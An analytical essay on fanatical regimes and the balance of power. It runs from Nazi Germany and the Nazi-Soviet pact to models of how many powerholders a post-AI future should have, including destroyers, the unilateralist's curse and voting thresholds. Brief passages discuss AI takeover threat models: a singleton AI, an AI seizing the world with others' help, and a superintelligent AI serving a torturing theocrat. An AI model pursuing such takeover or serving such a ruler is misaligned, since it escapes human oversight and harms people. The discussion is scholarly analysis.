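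Appeasement also weakened opposition inside Germany. Several senior officers had planned to arrest Hitler if he started a war over Czechoslovakia, but dropped the plan when he got the territory he wanted without one. Historians disagree about whether they would have gone through with it, but such a plot was more likely to succeed when foreign governments refused Hitler's demands.

Other countries also offered an escape, but a limited one. About 282,000 Jews had left Germany by September 1939, more than half of those who had lived there in 1933. Many more wanted to leave, but when delegates from 32 countries discussed the refugees at Évian in July 1938, almost none of their governments agreed to take more.

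### The pact between enemies

On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression treaty. Each had spent years describing the other as the greatest evil in the world. They divided Poland and much of the rest of Eastern Europe between them in a secret protocol. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September and the Soviet Union on the 17th.

Stalin had also been negotiating with Britain and France that summer. They wanted him to help defend Poland, but Poland refused to let his army in. Hitler could offer him territory and the prospect of the capitalist countries exhausting each other. Germany and the Soviet Union made a deal despite their incompatible ultimate aims because both could get what they wanted at the time.

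The Nazi-Soviet pact was a disaster for the people living between Germany and the Soviet Union. The Soviets shot about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners in 1940, while the Germans murdered Polish teachers, priests and landowners in the part of Poland they occupied. Soviet oil and grain helped Germany get around the British blockade, and the pact let Hitler attack France without fighting on two fronts. Stalin's police also handed German Communists over to the Gestapo, including Margarete Buber-Neumann, who went from a Soviet labour camp to the Nazi camp at Ravensbrück.

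The 1939 pact between Germany and the Soviet Union is a reason for caution about the hope that a moral compromise between different value systems will reduce suffering. Hitler and Stalin both gained from the pact, but their victims had no say in it, and it lasted less than two years.

### Killing under cover of war

The regime had tortured and murdered people in its camps since 1933, but almost all of its killing came after the war began. Hitler's physician Karl Brandt testified after the war that Hitler had planned as early as 1935 to wait for a war before killing disabled people, because he expected less resistance then. Hitler signed the authorisation for these killings in October 1939 and backdated it to 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland.

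About 70,000 patients had died in gas chambers by August 1941, when Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from his pulpit. Hitler stopped the gassings that month. The protest succeeded only partly, because doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and injection. Still, it shows that people with different values could restrain the regime when they had the support of an institution that Hitler was reluctant to attack in wartime. The churches never made a comparable protest on behalf of the Jews.

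War also brought most of the victims within Germany's reach. Germany had about half a million Jews in 1933, and Poland had more than three million. Of the roughly six million Jews whom the Nazis and their collaborators murdered, fewer than 200,000 came from Germany. Surrendering without a fight would not have saved the rest. Austria did so in 1938, and its new rulers persecuted its Jews at once and later murdered about 65,000 of them.

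Some states protected Jews even then. Denmark's Jews escaped by boat to neutral Sweden in October 1943. Bulgaria, a German ally, refused to deport about 48,000 Jews from its pre-war territory, although it handed over more than 11,000 from land it had occupied. In *Black Earth* (2015), the historian Timothy Snyder argues that Jews were much more likely to survive where a state still functioned than where Germany had destroyed it. Romania is a serious exception, because its own government killed hundreds of thousands of Jews.

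### Who stopped it, and when

Some Germans tried to remove Hitler. A carpenter, Georg Elser, nearly killed him with a bomb in November 1939, and a group of officers tried and failed to kill him in July 1944. The regime kept fighting until Soviet troops were in the centre of Berlin.

No country had entered the war to save the Jews. Britain and France fought because Hitler attacked Poland, the Soviet Union because Germany invaded Soviet territory, and the United States only after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on it. The Allies publicly condemned the extermination in December 1942 but did little to interrupt it beyond trying to win the war. Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in two weeks, while the Allies took more than five and a half years to defeat Germany. Soviet soldiers did most of the fighting on land, and about 27 million Soviet citizens died.

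Nazi Germany is still the strongest case in modern history for having states that a fanatic doesn't control. If Hitler had taken over a world government in 1933, there would have been no Red Army to reach Auschwitz in January 1945.

Before that, the same rivalry did a great deal of harm. Italy and Japan became Hitler's allies, Stalin supplied him, and Britain and France each hoped to avoid the losses that confronting him would bring. Some of these failures came from particular leaders' mistakes, but independent states will often be tempted to leave stopping an aggressor to someone else. The states that opposed Hitler mostly waited until he threatened them, and by then his army could conquer most of Europe.

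Victory gave the Allies control of Germany's laws as well as its territory. Hitler's government had extended the Enabling Act in 1937, 1939 and 1943. According to Brief History, which reprints a Bundestag fact sheet, the Allied Control Council abolished it on 20 September 1945. The western occupiers soon allowed free elections in their zones, but in the east Stalin replaced the Nazi dictatorship with another. Britain and France had gone to war for Poland's independence, but Poland did not have a freely elected government until after the Cold War.

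## A divided future in which one power is fanatical

In their essay on fanaticism, Althaus and co-authors describe a future in which nobody could end a fanatical regime by invading it, as the Allies ended Nazi rule in Germany. Advanced AI arrives, no country or company uses it to take over the world, and one of the surviving powers is such a regime. It permanently keeps a small share of all resources, for example 1 percent of the reachable universe, which they think could still contain an astronomical amount of suffering.

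A share of that size is realistic. Althaus and co-authors counted three states that were clearly governed by fanatical ideologies when they wrote: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these had about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its economic output. Their small size limits the harm their governments can do. But if people settle space, even 1 percent of the Milky Way would be at least a billion stars. A regime that could create digital minds could also hurt those minds, in addition to the people it already ruled.

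### How likely are several powers?

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, contrasts a future in which one AI system controls everything with one in which several powers coexist in a fairly stable balance. Althaus and co-authors find the second quite plausible. The world has nearly always had several powers, and even at the height of American dominance North Korea and Iran kept their independence and their nuclear programmes. Several American companies and China can build advanced AI. If progress is gradual, more than one of them may have powerful systems before anyone can dominate the rest, and nuclear weapons may keep deterring conquest for a while. But Althaus and co-authors also take seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI would give one actor a decisive advantage.

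Forecasters have moved towards expecting several powers. *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) is a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In October 2024, the 54 people who had answered it put the chance of a single controller at 50 percent. The forecast had fallen to 33 percent by November 2025 and, Althaus and co-authors report, to 26 percent by mid-January 2026, which leaves 74 percent for a world with several powers.

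These numbers are weak evidence. Only five more people had joined the forecast by November 2025, and the site does not plan to settle the question until 2050. In the October 2024 forecast, the range around the 50 percent estimate ran from 17 to 74 percent. The question also covers every kind of divided world, including one where every power is a liberal democracy, so the chance of a lasting fanatical power must be lower than 74 percent, perhaps much lower.

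### Why a fanatical regime might last

Protest movements have brought down many governments, but rarely the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Althaus and co-authors point out that the governments that protesters overthrew in the Philippines in 1986 and Tunisia in 2011 were not fanatical. Eastern Europe's communist governments fell in 1989 partly because Gorbachev had begun liberal reforms in the Soviet Union.

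AI could make resistance even harder by improving surveillance, censorship and propaganda. It could also prolong the ruler's life and so remove the hope of milder successors, as Caplan fears. Stalin's successors released more than a million prisoners within months of his death in 1953, and Mao's abandoned much of his programme. Rulers might avoid having successors through medicine or through "whole brain emulation", which means running a working copy of a person's brain on a computer.

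An immortal ruler might still change his mind, but Althaus and co-authors doubt that AI would lead him to. They imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and then obtains a superintelligent AI devoted to his interests. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. It might instead spare him the pain of learning this by reshaping the world to fit his beliefs. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier note by Althaus, argues that fanatical ideologies would resist even a long period of careful moral thought because they forbid criticism.

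Individual fanatics sometimes reform, as the essay acknowledges. Many Germans who had supported Hitler later accepted democracy, but only after his regime lost a war. Followers of a regime that is never defeated may never have a similar reason to reconsider.

Fanatical regimes also have serious weaknesses. Dogma hinders science, hatred makes it hard to find allies, and talented people leave if they can. Nazi Germany drove out Jewish physicists who then helped its enemies. Over many decades, such a regime should fall behind, but falling behind matters much less if stronger neighbours can't intervene. Althaus and co-authors put North Korea's economy at only about $30 billion, yet the country deters intervention because it could do enormous damage to an attacker. If new weapons or the distances between stars favour defence, a poor and backward regime could survive beside much richer ones.

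Outsiders may also lack the will to intervene. Wars kill people and cost money, and few voters care enough about strangers to pay for one. Most governments also respect each other's sovereignty, which usually helps to keep the peace. Outsiders may even support a fanatical regime against a common enemy, as Britain and the United States did when they sent Stalin weapons and supplies to fight Hitler.

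Lasting for a long time is much easier than lasting forever. A regime with a 0.1 percent chance of collapse or defeat each year would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years. To last permanently, it would have to push the yearly risk almost to zero, and nobody knows whether technology could do that. But a thousand years of torture would be terrible even if the regime eventually fell.

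### Containing a regime without rescuing its victims

Other powers have good selfish reasons to stop a fanatical regime from conquering them, but much weaker reasons to stop it from torturing people inside its own borders. Western armies helped keep the Soviet Union out of Western Europe for decades, but they did not free the prisoners in Soviet labour camps, many of whom were released only after Stalin died.

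Technology that favours defence would make containment easier but rescue harder, so Baumann suspects it may make s-risks worse. Other measures also affect containment and rescue differently.

| What other powers might do | Effect on the regime's expansion | Effect on cruelty inside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend their own territory** | Prevents conquest | None |
| **Agree on who may settle empty space** | Limits growth without war | Protects future victims, not present ones |
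| **Take in refugees** | Weakens the regime a little | Helps only people who can get out |
| **Pay for better treatment** | May give the regime more resources | Works only if the regime wants something more than it wants to punish |
| **Invade** | Can end it | Can end it, at the risk of a catastrophic war |

The agreement about empty space matters because a regime can grow without attacking anyone. Althaus and co-authors suggest that fanatics may care more than most people about expansion, citing the Nazis' efforts to raise birth rates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has worried more generally that value systems devoted to growth and power could outcompete gentler ones. A regime that starts with 1 percent of resources might therefore end up with much more, though most fanatics would probably refuse to give up their sacred values to grow faster.

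Victims also may not be able to flee. The most oppressive states stop people from leaving, and a digital mind might have no way to leave the computer it runs on. Persecution could continue even after every original enemy had been killed or driven out. The essay describes "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and finding new traitors. This happened during the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and China's Cultural Revolution. Althaus and co-authors admit that an endless purity spiral is far-fetched, but in principle the regime would always have someone left to punish.

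Dividing power among the regime's opponents can make rescue less likely even when they all care about the victims. Suppose nine decent powers would each give up 1 unit of wealth to end the cruelty, and a successful invasion would cost 5 units. Together they would be willing to pay 9, but none would invade alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. A single power with their combined wealth and the same concern for the victims would invade.

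Payment might prevent suffering when force does not. Althaus's earlier note and the discussion below it compare two kinds of actor who might cause suffering. A merely selfish actor might accept money to train AI systems by a slightly less efficient method that involves much less suffering. An actor who values the suffering itself, like the hateful ruler in the extortion example, would be much harder to buy off. Payments can also encourage a hateful power to use extortion. The essay cites a warning from the philosopher William MacAskill that agents might deliberately change their own preferences to value suffering so that others would pay them more to prevent it.

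### When no power has the right values

The other powers might not be decent. Carlsmith asks whether a balance of power would help if many agents shared control of the future but none had quite the right values. He is interested in "value fragility", the idea that even slightly different values lead to very different worlds when someone pursues them with extreme intensity. The standard example is an AI system that fills the universe with paperclips, leaving nothing people care about.

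Carlsmith has not found a strong argument that a future with several such systems would be better, though many people expect it to be. If the systems divide up the universe, one might make paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks, and someone who cares about none of these gains nothing from the variety.

Carlsmith considers several replies. Having more agents makes it more likely that one of them shares your values, but an exact match may still be unlikely. Rivals might stop each other from pursuing their goals to the extreme, though he struggles to think of a convincing example. Agents that must constantly deal with each other might also develop into something like a healthy ecosystem. He thinks this possibility deserves more study but doesn't yet see why the result would be good by the standards of someone whose values none of the agents share.

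Carlsmith's question is mainly about losing what is good, and avoiding deliberate cruelty is less demanding than preventing that loss. A universe full of paperclips and staples would be a terrible waste, but nobody would have to suffer in it. The powers that made them wouldn't need exactly the right values to avoid such cruelty, provided that none of them wanted suffering or used it to threaten the others.

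If one power is fanatical, though, indifferent neighbours are little help to its victims. A system that only wants staples will defend its staples against the fanatic, but it has no reason to free the fanatic's prisoners. Powers that care only about their own projects can contain a fanatic, but rescuing its victims requires at least one power that cares about other people's suffering and is able to act.

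A perfect bargain between the powers might not protect the victims either. Some theorists expect very capable agents to bargain so thoroughly that they act like a single agent with a mixture of everyone's goals. Carlsmith thinks this prediction needs its own evidence. If it is right, the number of powers would hardly matter, but their values still would, because a mixture that included a fanatic's goals might include some of the punishment the fanatic wanted.

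Carlsmith mentions one benefit that doesn't require anyone to have good values. If an AI system could seize the world only with the help of many others that had different goals, it would have to share what it gained, which would make the attempt less attractive. This might discourage fanatics too, since they tend to see rival fanatics as enemies, although Hitler and Stalin agreed to divide Poland.

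### How many people would want a hell?

Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how common it is to wish for eternal punishment. They kept the answers of the 1,084 people who passed two attention checks, gave a valid age, reported that they had answered honestly, and did not give wildly contradictory estimates of how many people deserve very happy lives and how many deserve unbearable pain.

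One statement was that if hell did not exist, we should create it. The researchers called people "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked separately how long punishment should last, and thought that at least 1 percent of people deserved it. This group made up 11 to 14 percent of the retained respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures were slightly lower for people who said they would create a system of eternal pain themselves, at 7 to 11 percent in the first three countries and 16 to 23 percent in the other three.

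Random clicking probably doesn't explain all of this. Three of the seven answers to the first question counted as agreement, and "forever" was one of eleven durations, so someone who chose at random would meet both conditions about 4 percent of the time. But careless people don't always answer randomly, and many respondents contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51 percent of the retained respondents agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 percent also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent met all three conditions. Only 13 percent of the people surveyed there had passed the initial checks.

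The differences between countries are especially hard to interpret. The researchers recruited American and British respondents through one online service, Prolific, and the others through another, Positly, and the two services attract different people. Among Americans, 39 percent of Prolific respondents were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 percent in a Positly sample, which was closer to representative surveys. Translation may also have changed the meaning of some questions. The survey can't reliably rank the six countries, but the Chinese answers are a reason not to assume that only religious people want eternal punishment.

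People may also answer an abstract question about evil without meaning that they would build a torture chamber. Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, gave about 900 people a description of a criminal case and found evidence against the claim that most people readily make retributive judgements, which treat an offender's deserved suffering as a reason to punish. The study was about ordinary punishment, so it doesn't contradict the figures on hell, but it is a reason to be cautious about how deep or widespread such attitudes are.

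A survey of the public is also weak evidence of what a particular regime would do. If one person rules, it hardly matters whether 5 or 25 percent of the subjects want a hell, unless their views affect who gets power or what the ruler dares to do. More worryingly, support for creating hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). If people with these attitudes are also more likely to seize power, a ruler may be more likely than a member of the public to want eternal punishment.

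### Separate territories or shared decisions

Althaus and co-authors describe a choice between giving each power broad sovereignty over its own territory and having the powers make decisions together. As an example of sovereignty, they cite MacAskill's 2018 suggestion to divide the universe equally among ten billion people and let them trade. They think he has since become more pessimistic about such plans.

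By their own rough estimate, 6 to 12 percent of the world's people are ideological fanatics. Dividing the universe equally among everyone would let these people run 6 to 12 percent of it as they liked, whereas they would be in the minority if everyone had an equal vote on shared decisions. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies mostly on old surveys about support for violence. Many of these people would never torture anyone, but even a tenth of them would control around 1 percent of a universe divided equally.

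Pooling decisions would not require anyone to change their values. Suppose one of a hundred equal powers is fanatical. If each is sovereign, the fanatical power can torture people in its territory. If the hundred powers vote on whether to allow this and can enforce the result, the fanatic loses by 99 votes to 1. The same hundred value systems exist in both cases, so the outcomes differ because of who has the final say over the fanatic's territory, not because of value diversity.

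Pooled decisions can still go wrong. If two moderate groups have 45 votes each and fanatics have the other 10, either group can win a 55-vote majority by promising to leave the fanatics' prisons alone. Requiring 67 votes would prevent this deal, but any 34 votes could then block a law, including a very beneficial one. A majority that hated the same people could also persecute them everywhere, as it could in a world state without rivals.

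Some arrangements would limit sovereignty without pooling every decision. In an online discussion, one commenter imagines giving everyone AI that reliably refuses to let its owners harm other people. Owners could then build planets however they liked but could not attack anyone else's. This would stop a fanatic from attacking other planets, but it would protect people on the fanatic's own planet only if the AI also counted them as "other people". Althaus and co-authors propose a founding charter for the future whose most important rule would forbid deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being.

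A shared decision needs enforcement, and Althaus and co-authors leave the problem of monitoring distant parts of space to future work. Timing seems crucial, because once a fanatical regime has impregnable defences, the other 99 powers could vote to free its prisoners but would have no way to reach them. Before any power has such defences, the others might make inspections a condition of letting it settle new territory.

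## A model that counts powerholders

Dividing the universe equally among ten billion people would give every fanatic some territory, so it matters how many people receive a share. *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number is about 10,000 to 1 million powerholders, if the only goal is a future close to the best possible one. Forethought published the article without naming an individual author, and the EA Forum's *Forethought* page dates it to 14 April 2026.

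The estimate combines several simple models. Most describe how extra powerholders might help, and one describes how a single powerholder might ruin the whole outcome. The models treat each powerholder as a random draw from living people, so adding powerholders also adds new values.

### Why a few good people might be enough

The main model, which Forethought credits to William MacAskill, begins with three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist ideal of someone devoted to helping others, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same resources for something else, such as copies of themselves or untouched space. "Easygoers" want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and care little about what happens beyond it.

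In the model, AI greatly speeds up technological progress, and then someone auctions off the resources of space. The easygoers bid up prices nearby, but distant galaxies stay cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value, so it would achieve all of it with a single bodhisattva and no rivals.

If bodhisattvas make up a fraction p of people and rivals a fraction q, these assumptions imply that N powerholders can expect to achieve

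p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

of the possible value. The part in square brackets is the chance that there is at least one bodhisattva or rival. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another is a rival, the expected value is about 1 percent with 100 powerholders, 9 percent with 1,000 and 43 percent with 10,000. It can never exceed 50 percent, however many people share power, because the two types are equally common.

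The number of powerholders at which the benefit levels off depends on how rare bodhisattvas are. Forethought multiplies rough guesses for the share of people who have a strong enough commitment to doing good, the right way of reflecting on their values and the right moral starting point. The result ranges from one person in four to one in a million. If it is one in four, a few dozen powerholders would be plenty.

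The auction also needs someone to enforce it. Without enforcement, a rival could take galaxies that a bodhisattva had paid for, and the outcome would depend on who had the stronger army.

### Paying for things together

Having more powerholders could also help people pay for moral public goods, which are things, such as an end to factory farming, that many people want for moral reasons. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains that people who care somewhat about such goods, but more about selfish ones, may all gain by agreeing to fund the moral goods.

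Suppose everyone gets a benefit of 1 from each unit of wealth they spend on themselves and a smaller benefit, m, from each unit that anyone spends on the public good. Nobody will pay for the good on their own. But if N people each contribute one unit, each of them gets N × m, so the deal is worthwhile once N is greater than 1/m. If m is 0.001, the deal needs more than 1,000 people. Forethought guesses that m is between one in a million and one, so adding people keeps helping up to about a million.

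How people's values are grouped can matter as much as how many people there are. Suppose twenty people value copies of themselves at 1, their own nation's glory at 0.8 and "hedonium" (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) at 0.11. If they all come from different nations, they do best by funding hedonium together, which is worth 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 to each person. If they come from four nations, with five people from each, each group does better by funding its own nation's glory, which is worth 5 × 0.8 = 4 to each member. Forethought uses these values to argue that twenty people from ten nations would all choose national glory, but with two people from each nation, hedonium is still worth more, at 2.2 compared with 1.6.

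Forethought also thinks that powerholders would reflect better on their own values if they had to argue with equals. Most of this benefit comes from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, or from one like-minded group to several. A larger group might include someone with a rare moral insight, but Forethought expects little further benefit after about 10,000 powerholders, because at least one of them would probably have asked an AI to search every known value system for such insights.

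### Adding destroyers

A "destroyer" is a powerholder who would wipe out a great deal of value. Some destroyers want the result for its own sake, like the "locusts" in Forethought's example, who value spreading through space as fast as possible. Others are ruthless or reckless enough to risk the destruction. They might threaten to trigger vacuum decay unless other powerholders make concessions. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical process in which empty space changes into a more stable state and destroys everything as the change spreads.

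In the model, one destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. Forethought's "wild guess" is that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. Under that guess, the chance that at least one powerholder is a destroyer keeps rising until there are about 100 million powerholders.

When there are few powerholders, adding another is worth the risk, because there is probably no bodhisattva yet and so a destroyer has little to ruin. Once there probably is a bodhisattva, adding another powerholder can do more harm than good. Forethought finds that this change happens at about 10,000 powerholders.

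If d is the share of people who are destroyers, the expected value becomes

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N].

Suppose again that bodhisattvas and rivals are each one person in 10,000. If destroyers are just as common, the best number of powerholders is about 5,500. If destroyers are one in 100 million, it is about 50,000. So when destroyers become 10,000 times as rare, the best number rises only about ninefold, and the expected value at that number rises from 19 percent of what is possible to almost 50 percent.

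Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage alone. The most plausible way would be to settle a distant part of space and prepare the destruction in secret. But the other powerholders would probably foresee this and could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

### Ten thousand people or ten creeds

Forethought acknowledges that real powerholders would probably resemble each other more than random people do. It expects this to be less of a problem if power ends up with a broad class, such as everyone who owns capital.

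The destroyer model shows how much this matters. The following arithmetic is not Forethought's, but its rate of one in 10,000 is the top of Forethought's range for destroyers. If 10,000 powerholders each independently have that chance of being a destroyer, the chance that at least one is a destroyer is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent. Averaged over the whole range of rates, this chance is about 9 percent.

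Suppose that the 10,000 fall into ten groups of 1,000, and that everyone in a group has identical values. There are still 10,000 powerholders, but the effective number of value systems is ten, so there are only ten independent chances of finding a destroyer or a bodhisattva. The chance of finding at least one destroyer falls from 63 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the chance of finding at least one bodhisattva falls just as far.

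Small groups count as much as large ones if a single person can do the damage. Suppose that 9,000 powerholders belong to one party and think alike, while the other 1,000 each have their own values. There are then 1,001 value systems, and the chance of at least one destroyer is about 9.5 percent, even though two randomly chosen powerholders would agree at least 81 percent of the time.

Grouping doesn't change the average number of destroyers, which is one among 10,000 powerholders whether there are ten value systems or 10,000. With ten groups there are usually no destroyers, but about once in a thousand cases there are 1,000. Grouping is therefore a great improvement if one destroyer is enough to ruin everything, but it doesn't change the expected amount of suffering if each cruel powerholder can only torture people in their own territory. In a universe divided among sovereign rulers, greater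 value diversity would make it more likely that someone is cruel, but each cruel ruler would probably control a smaller part.

Grouping also helps less against people who make threats. Ten thousand rulers may all believe in putting their own country first. If each controls a weapon, 10,000 people might still use one for extortion, and some will be more reckless than others. Forethought's single destroyer rate combines the danger from threats, which depends on the number of independent actors, with the danger that someone values destruction itself, which depends more on the number of value systems.

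### Mistakes by people who mean well

Even a group with perfect values can be dangerous if each member can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want the common good but judge a proposal differently. In one of its examples, each of twenty countries could cool the Earth by releasing aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead.

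If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the same formula as for destroyers, although nobody here wants to do harm. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person would approve the action about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent.

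The paper suggests that people in this position should share their information, or act alone only if the benefit looks large enough to allow for their own error. In a variant where the true values of proposals vary around zero, each of two people should act only on a proposal that looks better than 0.54, and each of four people only on one that looks better than 1. This is good advice for well-meaning people, but a destroyer would ignore it. Stopping a destroyer takes a rule that no one can break alone, such as one enforced by a weapon that needs several keys to fire.

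### How many people have to agree

Suppose instead that the 10,000 powerholders decide jointly by voting, and that everyone obeys the result. As in the earlier example, one person in 10,000 is a destroyer. Destroyers vote for a harmful proposal and against a good one, and everyone else does the opposite.

| Approvals needed | What can go wrong | 10,000 value systems | Ten value systems | One value system |
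|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any one** | The harmful proposal passes | 63% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| **More than half** | The harmful proposal passes | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.01% |
| **All 10,000** | The harmful proposal passes | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.01% |
| **All 10,000** | A destroyer blocks the good proposal | 63% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Value diversity makes harm much more likely if any one powerholder can act alone, but it almost removes the danger if a majority must agree, because thousands of independently chosen people are very unlikely to all be destroyers. No voting rule helps when everyone has the same values, since 10,000 people who think alike will approve whatever one of them would.

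Requiring everyone's consent also gives each destroyer a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and they mention Russia and China's vetoes of UN Security Council resolutions on the conflict in Syria. The parliament of Poland-Lithuania had a more extreme rule, first used in 1652, that let a single deputy end a session and cancel the laws it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use this veto, and reformers abolished it only in 1791, four years before the neighbouring powers divided up what remained of the country.

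*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies this trade-off among people who share goals but make mistakes. If more members have to approve a project, the group accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Suppose each of five members would approve 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones.

| Approvals needed | Bad projects accepted | Good projects accepted |
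|---|---|---|
| **One of five** | 67% | Almost 100% |
| **Three of five** | 6% | 94% |
| **Five of five** | 0.03% | 33% |

The best rule depends on the ratio of expected harm to expected benefit. Expected harm is the share of projects that are bad multiplied by the damage a bad one does, and expected benefit is the share that are good multiplied by the benefit of a good one. With the approval rates above, a majority of three is best if the ratio is between 1/4 and 4, four approvals are best if it is between 4 and 64, and unanimity is best if it is higher.

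Using a weapon that could end civilisation clearly belongs in the last group. Freeing people from torture doesn't, because the torture continues while the powerholders argue. Requiring unanimity also hurts the victims if rulers may do what they like until everyone agrees to forbid it. It would be safer to require very broad agreement before anyone may do something irreversible, and much less agreement to ban or stop cruelty, provided the group can enforce its decisions.

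### Ruthless people, cruelty and time

Treating powerholders as random draws also leaves out how they got power. Forethought acknowledges that many ways of concentrating power favour bad people. It thinks that accounting for this and for the unfairness of concentrated power would support a broader distribution than its models suggest.

Committees of random people may therefore look much safer than real ones. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) offers a convenient way to calculate the effect, using a model where any of several actors could end civilisation. An actor six times as likely as the others to do so counts as six actors. If the struggle for power raised each ruler's chance of being a destroyer from one in 10,000 to one in ten, ten independent rulers would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one, about the same as 10,000 random people. A coup by ten like-minded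 people might involve only one value system, but it would be the value system of people willing to stage a coup. Nobody knows how strong this selection is, and it presumably depends on whether people win power through elections or violence.

The model also assigns a value of zero to a future with a destroyer, as if the worst outcome were an empty universe. People who worry about extreme suffering think a universe full of torture would be much worse than an empty one. Suppose the best future is worth 1, bodhisattvas and rivals are each one person in 10,000, and destroyers are one in a million. If a destroyer brings the value to zero, the best number of powerholders is about 27,000. If a destroyer brings it to −10, the best number is about 11,000. At −100, every powerholder after the first lowers the expected value, as long as anyone can act alone.

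Cruel people may also be much more common than destroyers in Forethought's sense. The essay on fanaticism estimates that 6 to 12 percent of people are ideological fanatics. Even if only 1 percent of people would torture others on a large scale given the power, a group of 100 random powerholders would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include many. So choosing the right number of powerholders would do much less to prevent deliberate cruelty than making sure that none of them could torture people without the others' consent.

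Forethought's model draws the powerholders only once. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) instead gives each actor who could end civilisation the same chance of doing so every year. If there are N of them and the yearly chance is P, civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny). If each actor's yearly chance is one in a million, civilisation has an even chance of ending within 69 years with 10,000 actors, and within about 69,000 years with ten.

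The yearly model fits better if rulers die, lose power or change their minds, because each change can leave someone worse in power. Forethought's single draw fits better if powerholders live for a very long time and their values stay the same. A decent group might then remain safe indefinitely, but a cruel group would never be replaced by a kinder one.
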